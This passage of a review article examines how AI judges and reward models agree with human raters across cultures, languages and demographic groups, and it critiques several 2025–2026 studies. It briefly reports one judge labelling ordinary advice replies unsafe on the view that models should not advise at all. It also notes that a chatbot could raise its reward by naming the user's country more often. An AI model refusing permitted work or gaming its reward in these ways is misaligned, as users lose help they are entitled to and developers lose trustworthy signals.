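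The idea is promising, but these results probably overstate how well it works. The researchers tested the method on the same dataset that supplied the value frequencies, so the gain might be smaller on new dilemmas. The 5-point figure is also surprisingly low. With 32 independent runs per dilemma, a model exactly as divided as people would still miss by about 7 points on average by chance.

### The same verdict for different reasons

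A judge that gives the right verdict for the wrong reason may fail when the case changes. Machidon and colleagues therefore had people and models choose their reasons from fixed lists. For commonsense items, respondents who called an act wrong selected one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. For deontology items, they classified the excuse as making the duty impossible to fulfil, irrelevant to the duty, morally right or morally wrong, and could add principles from the same list of ten. For justice items, they chose a reason such as "deserved" or "not deserved".

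Where raters could choose several principles, the researchers measured the overlap between two raters by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If an annotator picks harm and promise-keeping and a model picks harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, for an overlap of 0.33. For the single-choice lists, the researchers measured the share of items on which two raters made the same choice.

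| Reasons compared | Two annotators | Annotator and model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, deontology items | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Status of the excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Reason in justice items | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The reasons given by models and people overlap by 0.24, only slightly less than the 0.27 overlap between two people. In every row, models share fewer reasons with people than people share with each other, but the gap is at most ten points. The larger difference is that frontier models resemble one another far more closely than the annotators do. A panel of such models would make it seem that there is one settled moral rationale when people have several.

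Models consistently favour certain reasons, which is the better evidence of a real difference from people. On deontology items, people most often called the excuse irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of choices), while the frontier models called it morally wrong 57.0% of the time. In one item, someone who is asked to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car does not cancel a toll, but every model called it morally wrong, apparently because of the theft.

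Promise-keeping was the principle annotators cited most often on the deontology items, at 26.9% of mentions, and models chose it much less often. If the daughter had promised her late mother that she would look after her father, people who think in terms of promises might change their minds and prefer the advice to go home. A judge that had agreed with them on the original question by weighing harm and respect might keep its verdict. The experiment did not test altered cases like this, so the risk of such disagreement is an inference from the reasons that models gave.

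Some of the reported differences in reasons may come from differences in verdicts. The researchers calculated how often each group chose each reason across all items, including those where people and models disagreed. In the justice items, a rater who finds an expectation unreasonable will naturally choose "not deserved". Part of the frontier models' greater use of that reason, 46.0% against 37.3%, may come from cases like the truck seller's. Machidon and colleagues also warn that a stated reason does not prove what caused a model's verdict.

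Russo and colleagues found a similar narrowing in free-text explanations. They used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation and grouped them into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the prompt asked models for a concise explanation, while Reddit users wrote whatever they liked. But if models also emphasise autonomy when judging replies, they would favour the advice that leaves the daughter where she is.

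### Agreeing about the answers but not about which is better

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of other models' answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. It separated two steps in a verdict. A judge first perceives that one answer is, say, more specific and the other more cautious, and then decides which quality matters more.

Seven people then rated 23 of the pairs, chosen by hand, on two or three attributes each. Two raters agreed on 92.3% of the attribute comparisons and on 62.1% of the overall preferences. The human majority matched the majority of AI judges on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, and the people tied on the other. On overall preference, the majorities matched in only 13 of the 22 cases where people had a majority.

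In one case, a user asked for the best home workout. Answer A said it depends on the person and recommended seeing a doctor and a trainer. Answer B listed six exercises and some cardio. All seven people and all 21 AI judges rated B more specific, and nearly all rated A more heavily qualified. Six of the seven people preferred B overall, while the AI judges split 11 to 10.

In that near-tie, one different vote by an AI judge would have changed the AI majority's verdict, which points to a weakness in the figure of 13 out of 22. The researchers picked 21 of the 23 cases because AI judges disagreed about them, so many of the AI majorities are thin. If people and AI judges had both chosen at random, they would have matched on at least 13 of 22 cases about a quarter of the time. The result shows that people and AI judges can see the same qualities and still differ on the verdict, but it doesn't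 estimate how often they differ in general. The cases also concern everyday matters such as leftover bananas and electricity bills, not moral questions.

How much AI judges agree with each other on attributes depends partly on how the researchers counted agreement. They asked about each attribute twice, with the answers in both orders, and used only comparisons in which both judges gave consistent replies. On the pairs suitable for this test, judges agreed 90.7% of the time on attributes and 77.1% on overall preference. With a single reading of each attribute, the figures were 76.5% for attributes and 76.7% for preference. When the researchers also counted "no clear difference" as a reply, chance-corrected agreement was lower on attributes than on preferences. Judges therefore agree about the qualities they can detect reliably, but often disagree about whether there is a difference.

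Some of the 87 attributes are directly relevant to value-laden responses. For these attributes, the table shows how often two judges agreed when they had preferred different answers overall, and how often both judges gave a consistent reply. It excludes two small models with severe position bias.

| Attribute | Agreement between judges | Comparisons with consistent replies from both |
|---|---|---|
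| Moralising | 96% | 12% |
| Harmfulness | 94% | 6% |
| Empathy | 90% | 5% |
| Neutrality | 78% | 5% |
| Respectfulness | 72% | 12% |

Judges with opposite preferences nearly always agree on which answer moralises more, at least in the minority of pairs where they see a clear difference. They disagree more about respect, because a reply that tells a daughter what she owes her father may seem respectful of the family to one judge and disrespectful of her to another. For attributes like this, judges' differing values already affect how they perceive the reply.

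Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's priorities by fitting a weight to each attribute so that the judge's attribute comparisons best predicted its overall choices. The weights were stable when they refitted them on different halves of the data, but differed considerably between judges. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. Replacing a judge's own weights with weights fitted to the preferences recorded in each dataset raised average agreement with those preferences from 66.5% to 72.0%, without changing the model.

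On value questions, a developer could therefore ask the judge only which reply emphasises duty more and which emphasises independence more, and let people decide how much weight each value gets. But weights fitted to everyone's votes together would still represent one compromise. If raters split 60 to 40 between duty and independence, those weights will favour the same side in every similar comparison.

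### Replies to people in distress

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest case for trusting AI judges over human raters. The researchers used AI judges to score models' replies in conversations about grief, loneliness and relationships, which are close to the daughter's question. They argue that human ratings can't serve as a standard here, because people agree too little, their ratings vary with culture and favour longer replies, and few human evaluations are repeated. They put the correlation between human raters at about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. Individual judges from five model families reached 0.47 to 0.63, and the five together reached about 0.84, which the researchers describe as at or above the human ceiling.

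The 0.84 measures consistency among judges, and pooling raters raises consistency whoever they are. If two single raters correlate at r, a standard formula predicts that averages of k such raters will correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For five people with r = 0.45, this gives 2.25 / 2.8, or about 0.80. The formula is only a rough guide here because the human and AI figures come from different tasks, but it suggests that most of the apparent advantage comes from comparing five judges with one person.

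The judges agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other. On a separate set of emotional-support conversations with human ratings, the correlation between judges and people was about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that 0.40 is no better than the agreement between people, and that their checks do not replace a study in which people use the same scoring criteria. The judges could agree so closely with each other because they share a view of good support that many distressed people do not hold.

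Their results give a good reason to score qualities separately. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale. The average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32, so anyone who looked only at the overall score would have missed the change. Telling the model to listen instead of solving the problem raised the score by more than it had fallen.

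### Criteria that judges interpret differently

Separate criteria help only if judges understand them in the same way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports how six AI judges answered six yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o-mini's replies. One group of 300 requests asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and another of 56 concerned violence and similar harms. The study had no human labels, so it measures only whether the AI judges agree with one another. These are the results in English, with raw agreement beside Krippendorff's alpha.

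| Criterion | Advice: raw | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Explains its decision | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Gives warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Is helpful | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Is safe | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is culturally sensitive | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

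On the advice requests, explanation is a more reliable criterion than cultural sensitivity when measured by alpha, which corrects for chance, although its raw agreement is lower, at 77% against 85%. Most judges gave the same answer about cultural sensitivity to nearly every reply, so chance alone would produce about 82% agreement. For explanation, where the answers were evenly mixed, chance would produce about 50%. On the violence requests, the judges' 54% agreement about cultural sensitivity is barely above the 52% expected by chance.

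Some of the disagreement is about principle and could remain even if all six judges assessed a reply equally carefully. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice replies unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly labeled them safe. A vote would settle the label, but the result would depend on how many of the developer's chosen judges apply Haiku's standard.

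A single judge may also define cultural sensitivity inconsistently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations for English replies and their Hindi translations, and found that the model sometimes used any mention of local details as the criterion and at other times the absence of stereotypes or discrimination. A reply that quotes prices in rupees could meet the first criterion but fail the second.

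## Agreement with raters from different countries and groups

Many people expect AI judges to favour Western norms, because language models tend to give Western answers when asked for opinions. Psychologists raised a related concern about their own field in 2010, when Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan used the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the unusual societies that supplied most of its research subjects. In 2023 several teams reported a similar skew in language models. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that models' survey answers matched some groups of people better than others. Yong Cao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers shifted towards American values when the questions were in English.

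These studies measured models' answers to questions, which may not predict how the models score replies. A model could answer that a grown daughter owes her father good care but not her presence, and still give 4 out of 5 both to a reply that tells her to go home and to one that tells her she can stay where she is. To find a cultural skew in a judge, researchers need to have people from at least two cultures rate the same items and compare the judge with each group separately. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) did both.

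### American and Chinese raters on the same pictures

The test has 626 items, each a picture with a question that asks for a rating from 1 to 5. Half of the pictures show American food, clothing or buildings, and half show counterparts from mainland China. The researchers wanted disagreements like the one over convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality but which in China can mean a fresh and reliable meal. Five American and five Chinese raters scored every item.

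The American raters largely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86), as did the Chinese raters (0.74). The correlation between the two groups was −0.12, so an item that one group liked was, if anything, slightly less popular with the other. The groups agreed on which culture nearly every picture belonged to, but disagreed about how good the things in the pictures were.

Six models that can read images then scored the same items under ten prompts. Three came from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). The table shows the average distance, in points, between the judges' scores and each pool's consensus, with the distance between the two pools for comparison.

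| Pictures | Judges' error against American raters | Judges' error against Chinese raters | Distance between the pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.77 |

Overall, the judges agreed more with the Chinese raters, the opposite of what the survey studies suggest. But in the first two rows, they agreed more with the Americans on American pictures and more with the Chinese on Chinese pictures. A judge with consistently Western or Chinese taste would have agreed more with the same group on both sets of pictures.

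This is mostly because the judges rarely give low scores, a pattern Lee and colleagues call a positivity floor. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of scores were 1 or 2. On the 213 items where the American raters' consensus was 2 or lower, the judges scored that low only 10% to 24% of the time. The judges also barely distinguished the two sets of pictures, scoring the American ones 0.16 points higher on average. American raters scored the American pictures 2.20 points higher, and Chinese raters scored them 0.85 points lower.

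A judge with no preference between the meals could produce the same pattern. Suppose American raters give an American meal a 4 and a Chinese meal a 2, while Chinese raters give the American meal a 3 and the Chinese meal a 4. A judge that gives everything a 4 has an average error of 1 against the Americans and 0.5 against the Chinese. It appears to lean towards China only because the American raters in this example were harsher about the other country's food than the Chinese raters were.

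Lee and colleagues accept that the direction of the skew depends on which pool was more generous on the items they chose, but they argue that the floor doesn't fully explain the skew and that the judges also default to one culture's norms. Their evidence is that the skew on Chinese pictures survived when they told the judges to answer as Americans, and that every judge's scores correlated better with the Chinese ratings. The correlation is a fair point, because a uniform rise in scores wouldn't change it. But a floor also erases the differences among bad items, which lowers the correlation most with the pool that used the bottom of the scale more.

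A check with real photographs further weakens the case that the judges lean towards Chinese raters overall. The researchers had used an image generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image, to keep lighting and composition the same across each pair, so they repeated the test on 60 photographs. The judges leaned towards the Chinese raters by 0.18 points on the Chinese photographs and towards the American raters by 0.39 on the American ones, which averages to a lean of about 0.10 towards the Americans. Lee and colleagues present the check as confirming their result, but it confirms only that the judges lean towards the raters whose culture the picture shows.

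Ten people can't represent two countries, and the researchers recruited these ten through university groups. All were between 24 and 30, knew both cultures well and spent at least ten hours a week on the relevant country's social media. The researchers also discarded draft items on which both cultures would agree, such as a picture of instant noodles, so the correlation of −0.12 doesn't measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

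The pattern still matters for value-laden responses. Suppose raters in one country give the advice to move home a 4 and the advice to stay a 2, raters in another country do the reverse, and the judge gives both a 4. The judge then matches each country's score for the reply that country prefers and rates the other reply too high. A developer who checked the judge against only one country's raters would find a moderate error and could not tell that the judge favored neither country's preference. *Jury Duty* did not test pairwise choices, so it doesn't show which of two replies these judges would pick.

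It does illustrate how a judge can agree with people more than people agree with each other. The best judge had a weighted kappa of 0.27 with the human pool it matched better, while the kappa between the two human pools was below zero. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool separately, which would have made this immediately clear.

### Where the model was built

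On Chinese pictures, both American-built and Chinese-built judges were closer to the Chinese raters than to the American raters. The American-built judges had an error of 1.00 against the Chinese raters and 1.74 against the Americans. The gap was a little wider for the Chinese-built judges, with errors of 0.88 and 1.92. If a judge's norms came mainly from its developers' country, the American-built judges should have been closer to the American raters.

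Lee and colleagues estimated the effect of origin at about 0.10 points after controlling for the picture and the prompt. The effect was not significant when they measured fit by correlation instead of error. Three models from each country are too few to tell whether such a small difference comes from the training data, the people who labelled it or something unrelated to nationality. Using a judge from another country would apparently do little to change whose standards it applies.

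### Personas and examples as remedies

Telling the judge whose standards to use reduced its error in *Jury Duty*. Eight of the paper's ten prompts gave the judge a persona, either a typical American or a typical Chinese person, in a short or detailed version and in English or Chinese. When the persona matched the culture in the picture, the average error against that culture's raters was 0.81 points, compared with 1.09 when it did not. The language of the prompt and the amount of detail made almost no difference.

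Personas were much less effective at getting models to give low scores. Even the most effective American persona raised the share of low scores to only 22% to 27% on items that Americans disliked. On Chinese pictures, only Llama 4 Scout was ever closer to the American consensus than to the Chinese one.

Lee and colleagues also looked for the best result that any judge achieved with any prompt. The lowest error was 1.26 against American raters on Chinese pictures and 0.96 against Chinese raters on American pictures. They treat this gap as a bias that no persona can remove, but the two groups of raters were much further apart on Chinese pictures to begin with. As a share of that distance, the errors are 58% and 70%, so the closest match to the Americans was relatively better. Each judge's best results, averaged across all six judges, are 69% and 72%, which is almost no asymmetry.

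Showing the judge rated examples made matters slightly worse. The researchers placed five rated pictures before each question, one for each score from 1 to 5, so the examples showed that people do give low scores. The judge still gave a 1 or a 2 to only 11% to 13% of Chinese pictures, about as often as before, and it gave 5s more often. Errors against the American raters rose by 0.04 to 0.09 points, and errors against the Chinese raters fell by about as much. The results were nearly the same whether the example ratings came from Americans or from Chinese people, which suggests that the judges did not learn either group's taste from them. Five examples may be too few, and *Jury Duty* did not try a larger number or train a judge on either group's ratings.

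### Raters in twelve countries

Tests with more countries have so far had less of this control. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, hired 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, India, the Philippines, France and the United States. The raters read short exchanges in English and decided whether an AI system had shown a given fault fully, partly or not at all. The faults included political bias, implicit stereotyping and encouraging a user's delusions. In one exchange, a user in the Philippines wanted help keeping a log based on *usog*, a folk explanation of illness. The assistant named medical causes first but agreed to help with the log, and raters had to decide whether helping counted as endorsing the belief.

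The exchanges covered 11 such questions, and the 12 countries' majorities agreed on only one. Raters from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the others about stereotypes. The differences did not divide the West from the rest, however, and Ayad and colleagues note that strictness cut across regions. (They report that four questions drew opposite majorities, while the caption to their chart says that eight drew all three possible labels, which would mean at least eight.)

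Claude Opus 4.5 agreed best with the majorities, with a weighted kappa of 0.63, and Gemini 3 Flash was nearly level. All four judges did best in the countries where the raters agreed most with one another, whereas a judge with Western norms should do best in Western countries. Nigeria's raters agreed most with one another, with a kappa of 0.54, and the judges also matched their majority well. Agreement within the French, British and Canadian groups was only between 0.10 and 0.17.

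When raters often disagree with each other, any judge will have trouble matching their majority label. Suppose each question has two possible labels, and a judge always gives the one that most people in the country would choose. In a country where each rater picks that label 90% of the time, a majority of five raters will match the judge on 99% of items. In a country where each rater picks it 60% of the time, the majority will match the judge on about 68%. The judge would score far lower in the second country, even though it always gives the most popular label in both.

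*CuBEs* has a more serious problem as a test of cultural skew, because raters in different countries did not rate the same items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a separate set of exchanges for each country, along with a ready-made reason for each possible answer. If Pakistani raters gave harsher ratings for stereotyping, they may have had stricter standards, or their exchanges may have contained worse stereotypes.

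The same uncertainty affects its most striking result. Gemini 3 Flash gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average political bias score of 8.8 out of 10 in scenarios that named no country, but 2.7 in scenarios set in the 12 countries. The scenarios without a country tended to be about conflicts between American conservatives and progressives, while the others involved religion and colonial history. Claude may have shown less bias in the country-specific scenarios, the judge may have missed more of it, or the scenarios may have been less provocative. Human ratings of the same conversations could separate these explanations, but the main experiment used only the AI judge.

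### Mistakes that local readers notice

An AI judge that doesn't prefer Western answers may still approve them because it fails to detect their errors. *JuICE* (2026) tests for this with 1,050 long answers written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The answers are stories, creative ideas and practical advice, in English and in each country's main language. Native speakers marked the passages that were culturally or linguistically wrong. In one story, a character in Bangladesh went to a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where readers associate it with funerals.

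Ten AI judges then searched the answers for mistakes. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the marked passages, and 46% of the passages it flagged were marked ones, giving an F1 score of 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Judges did best on language mistakes and false facts. They did worst when an answer left out something local readers considered essential. Even the six strongest judges found only 19% to 31% of these omissions. A reply to the daughter could fail in this way if it never mentioned relatives whom everyone in her community would expect to have a say. A judge that checked the reply sentence by sentence would miss the omission, because each sentence would be correct.

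The benchmark probably understates the judges' precision, because a passage counted as a mistake only if every human validator agreed. Some of the false alarms may be real mistakes on which people differ. The benchmark may also overrate some judges. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 helped find candidate mistakes, which people then checked, and newer models from the same two companies scored highest. No judge found more than 48% of the mistakes that human annotators had found themselves, and on these Gemma 4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro or slightly better.

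These results don't establish a Western skew either. Subtler mistakes made up 70% of those the human annotators found in American answers, compared with 36% for answers in Bengali. *JuICE* warns against comparing scores between countries because the answers contained different mistakes of varying difficulty. It is safer to conclude that judges are weak at noticing cultural mistakes in all four countries.

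Telling the judge what to look for helped a little more than giving it a persona might. When given definitions and examples of each kind of mistake, Gemma 4 found about 7 percentage points more of the subtle mistakes. It also raised more false alarms, so its F1 score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. When given only examples of factual and language mistakes, it became worse at finding most kinds of subtle mistakes.

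### Reward models and cultural labels

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models in a similar way. Each of its 8,576 prompts comes with four answers, one written to fit the culture in question and three written to fit the wrong culture. The prompts cover ten languages and four subjects: everyday knowledge, values, safety and figures of speech. The best overall score was 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. These are four of the leading scorers. The first two are general language models acting as judges, and the other two are trained reward models.

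| Scorer | German | Chinese | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.4% | 81.4% | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 78.3% | 71.5% | 70.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.1% | 74.9% | 75.9% | 67.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.3% | 71.9% | 77.5% | 66.9% |

English was the best language for INF-ORM but among the worst for the two general models. Arabic was difficult for all four scorers. The prompts differ between languages, so these gaps reflect both the scorers' ability and the difficulty of the questions, but they don't match any simple division between Western and other cultures.

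Values were the hardest of the four subjects, and results on them varied most across cultures. The prompts came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about family, religion and politics. A high score shows that a reward model can pick the answer written to fit a particular country, but not whose values the model follows when nobody has named a country, as is usual when people ask for advice.

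The weaker reward models often relied on cultural labels instead of content. The researchers took 300 items about everyday knowledge and edited the answers. In some, they changed the cultural fact but kept the label, so that a description of a Chinese custom, for example, would be wrong but still contain the word "Chinese". In others, they kept the fact and removed the label, translated the answer or rephrased it. The best reward models' scores changed a lot when the fact changed and only a little after the other edits. The weaker models showed the opposite pattern. A chatbot trained against a weaker model could get a higher reward by mentioning the user's country more often, without giving advice that suits people there.

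### The same answer in another language

Translation allows a cleaner experiment because the content can stay the same while the language changes. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges and four reward models identical questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Languages with little training data received higher scores, the opposite of what a bias against them would produce. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored near the top and English, French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom, with a gap of about half a point on a five-point scale between the highest and lowest languages. Among reward models, a language's average score tended to fall as its share of web pages rose (a rank correlation of −0.81).

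Higher scores in a language can leave its speakers less protected from harmful replies. Suppose a developer blocks every reply that scores below 3.5, and a harmful reply scores 3.3 in English and 3.7 in Hindi. The filter protects only the English speaker. Zhou and colleagues found such a case with the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" One reward model scored a reply that accepted the premise at −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so the same cut-off would block it only in English. The model still correctly ranked a reply that challenged the premise higher in both languages. Pairwise tests miss the problem because both replies in a pair are in the same language, so their scores rise together and the ranking stays correct.

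Across the reward models, the share of answers above a common cut-off differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. A separate cut-off for each language would help, but it requires software to identify the language, which people can confuse by mixing two languages in one message. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard tool classified 44% of the mixed prompts as English. The lower English cut-off then applied to content that the reward model scored on its higher Hindi scale.

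Scores were higher in languages whose text the models predicted less well, which leads Zhou and colleagues to suggest that judges are more lenient when they are less certain. This seems at odds with the evidence that judges prefer familiar text when they compare answers in one language, but the two effects may be separate. Uncertainty also explains only part of the gap between languages, because language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for uncertainty.

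A judge's choice between two answers can also change when the text is translated. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) translated all 419 pairs of answers in LLMBar into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. In each pair, one answer objectively follows the instructions better. Four judges changed their verdicts on 10.7% to 14.4% of comparisons, and all four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%.

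The judges are somewhat worse at evaluating answers in Chinese, but they don't favor an answer for being in English. When Yin asked them to compare a good answer with its Chinese translation, they rated the two as tied 82% to 98% of the time, and they chose the Chinese version more often in the remaining cases.

Some of the verdicts would probably have changed without translation, but Yin did not measure how often the judges give different verdicts on an identical prompt. A model did the translating, and it may have fixed or introduced mistakes. Leaving out 19 suspicious items made little difference, but the check that flagged them only caught missing text and changed numbers. The fall in accuracy is better evidence than the count of changed verdicts, since random changes alone would not lower all four judges' scores in Chinese.

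An earlier, less favorable result is harder to interpret. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models mark correct answers in 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3 between a model's verdicts in different languages. But because every answer was correct, a good judge would accept nearly all of them, and chance agreement, which kappa discounts, would be very high. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. Chance agreement at that acceptance rate is about 95.4%, so its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time. Some of the other low kappas reflect real inconsistency, especially in mathematics, where the judges rejected many correct answers.

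### Race, education and demographic profiles

Differences within a country can be as important as differences between countries. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with 971 people who had rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were. All three tasks used a five-point scale. The researchers read off the probability that a model gave to each point and compared it with the spread of ratings from each group, using the score

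s = 1 − D/4,

where D is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one spread into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move. A score of 1 is a perfect match. If every rating were off by one step, D would be 1 and s would be 0.75.

The models came closest to White raters and to raters with a college degree when they weren't told whose view to take. They matched men and women about equally well. For chat models, the kind developers use as judges, the average difference between White and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to shifting about a fifth of the probability by one step. The difference was nearly twice as large in the raw models that developers turn into chat models. Occhipinti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schäfer and colleagues that found the same pattern in two commercial models, which were furthest from Black raters and showed no difference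 by gender.

Group size can distort such a comparison. Each text had only about six ratings, so a smaller group might contribute one or two. A single rating puts the whole group at one point on the scale, so a model that spreads its probability across the scale will look far from the group whatever the rater thinks. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also compared groups with equal numbers of raters and checked how often a model's most likely label was the group's most common one. The tasks also differ from a judge's usual work, because the models rated people's messages rather than other models' replies.

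A model can also be given a demographic profile instead of a national persona, but the profile can hide disagreement within the group. One Reddit comment complained about laws that tell women what they can do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. The four men who rated it all chose the second or third point. With no profile, Llama 70B scored 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women. With a male profile, its score against the men rose to 0.91. With a female profile, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", an answer only two of the four women gave, and its score against the women rose only to 0.67.

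Occhipinti and colleagues report that profiles had little average effect on chat models over all texts, but moved them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, most of all when judging offensiveness. Combining two attributes, such as race and gender, made the harm worse on that task. The raw models did not show this asymmetry, so the researchers suspect it comes from the training that turns them into chat models. Developers usually add profiles to represent the groups that a default judge neglects, but this method did worst for those groups.

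Profiles may fail because demographic labels are poor predictors of an individual's views. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which a rater's own earlier ratings or stated values predicted new ratings better than demographic labels. Similarly, in the earlier experiment on Reddit dilemmas, assigning a model an age and gender did not bring it closer to the human split, but assigning a varied set of values did. If a developer wants a judge to represent people who believe that children owe their parents their presence, it is probably better to describe that belief than to name a nationality that supposedly holds it.

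### Which versions of the claim hold

The best-supported version of the Western-skew claim is narrow. Open-weight models given no profile match White, college-educated raters modestly better than other groups on three rating tasks. There is also reasonable evidence that judges are less accurate in Chinese than in English, but this is a difference in competence that better multilingual judges could remove without any change in values.

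Studies with participants from different countries give little support to the broader claim that judges score by Western taste. In *Jury Duty*, judges agreed more with whichever pool of raters was more generous, and the design of *CuBEs* can't show a skew in either direction. Scores in 23 languages contradict the claim that judges mark down languages other than English. Developers who correct for a Western skew by raising the scores of non-English answers could therefore make the existing leniency worse.

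None of these experiments had people in several countries rate the same pair of replies to a moral question. The survey studies may be right about such replies, since a judge can score both replies highly but must pick one in a pairwise comparison. To find out, researchers could show the pair of replies written to the daughter, and many similar pairs, to enough raters in each country to measure how divided that country is. They would then have to compare the judge's choices with each country's split instead of with one pooled majority.

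## Audits of values in released judges and reward models

Researchers can also audit a judge's values without recruiting raters. They give a finished judge or reward model texts that express different values and record which ones it scores higher. The scores alone can't show whether a higher score reflects bias or a better text, but they can show which values a model favors before a developer trains a chatbot with it, and sometimes where that preference came from.

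### Love, freedom and the base model

Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model, the base model, on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the base model's values remain after this training. They audited ten open-weight reward models from the top 40 of RewardBench, a public ranking based on tests of chat, reasoning and safety. Four started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3 family.

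The method came from a 2025 study by several of the same researchers, who scored every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, favored variants of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues' main test used 54 differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. Because scoring a whole vocabulary takes a separate run of the model for each token, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One supplied 263 words related to either agency, meaning individual goals (freedom, success, ability), or communion, meaning relationships (love, family, friendship). The other supplied 2,040 words related to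 care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as moral themes.

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random result from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

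The "worst thing" prompts test whether a model gives certain words high scores whatever the question. If it did this for "freedom", it would rank the word high as both the best and the worst thing in the world. The pattern reversed for agency and communion, as it should if the scores reflect values, and also for care, which the Gemma-based models favoured. But the differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction for best and worst, so they may have more to do with the words than with any moral view.

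The Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33). The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have explained part of the difference. To find its source, Christian and colleagues measured the probability that small versions of the base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to each agency and communion noun as the next word after the prompt. The same split appeared in both the versions tuned to follow instructions and the raw versions that had only learned to predict text, so it was present before anyone trained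 these models on human preferences.

They also compared the two models' probabilities over all the tokens they share. A simple ratio would exaggerate differences between tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the score is 0.3 × ln 5, or about 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger ratio but a score of almost zero.

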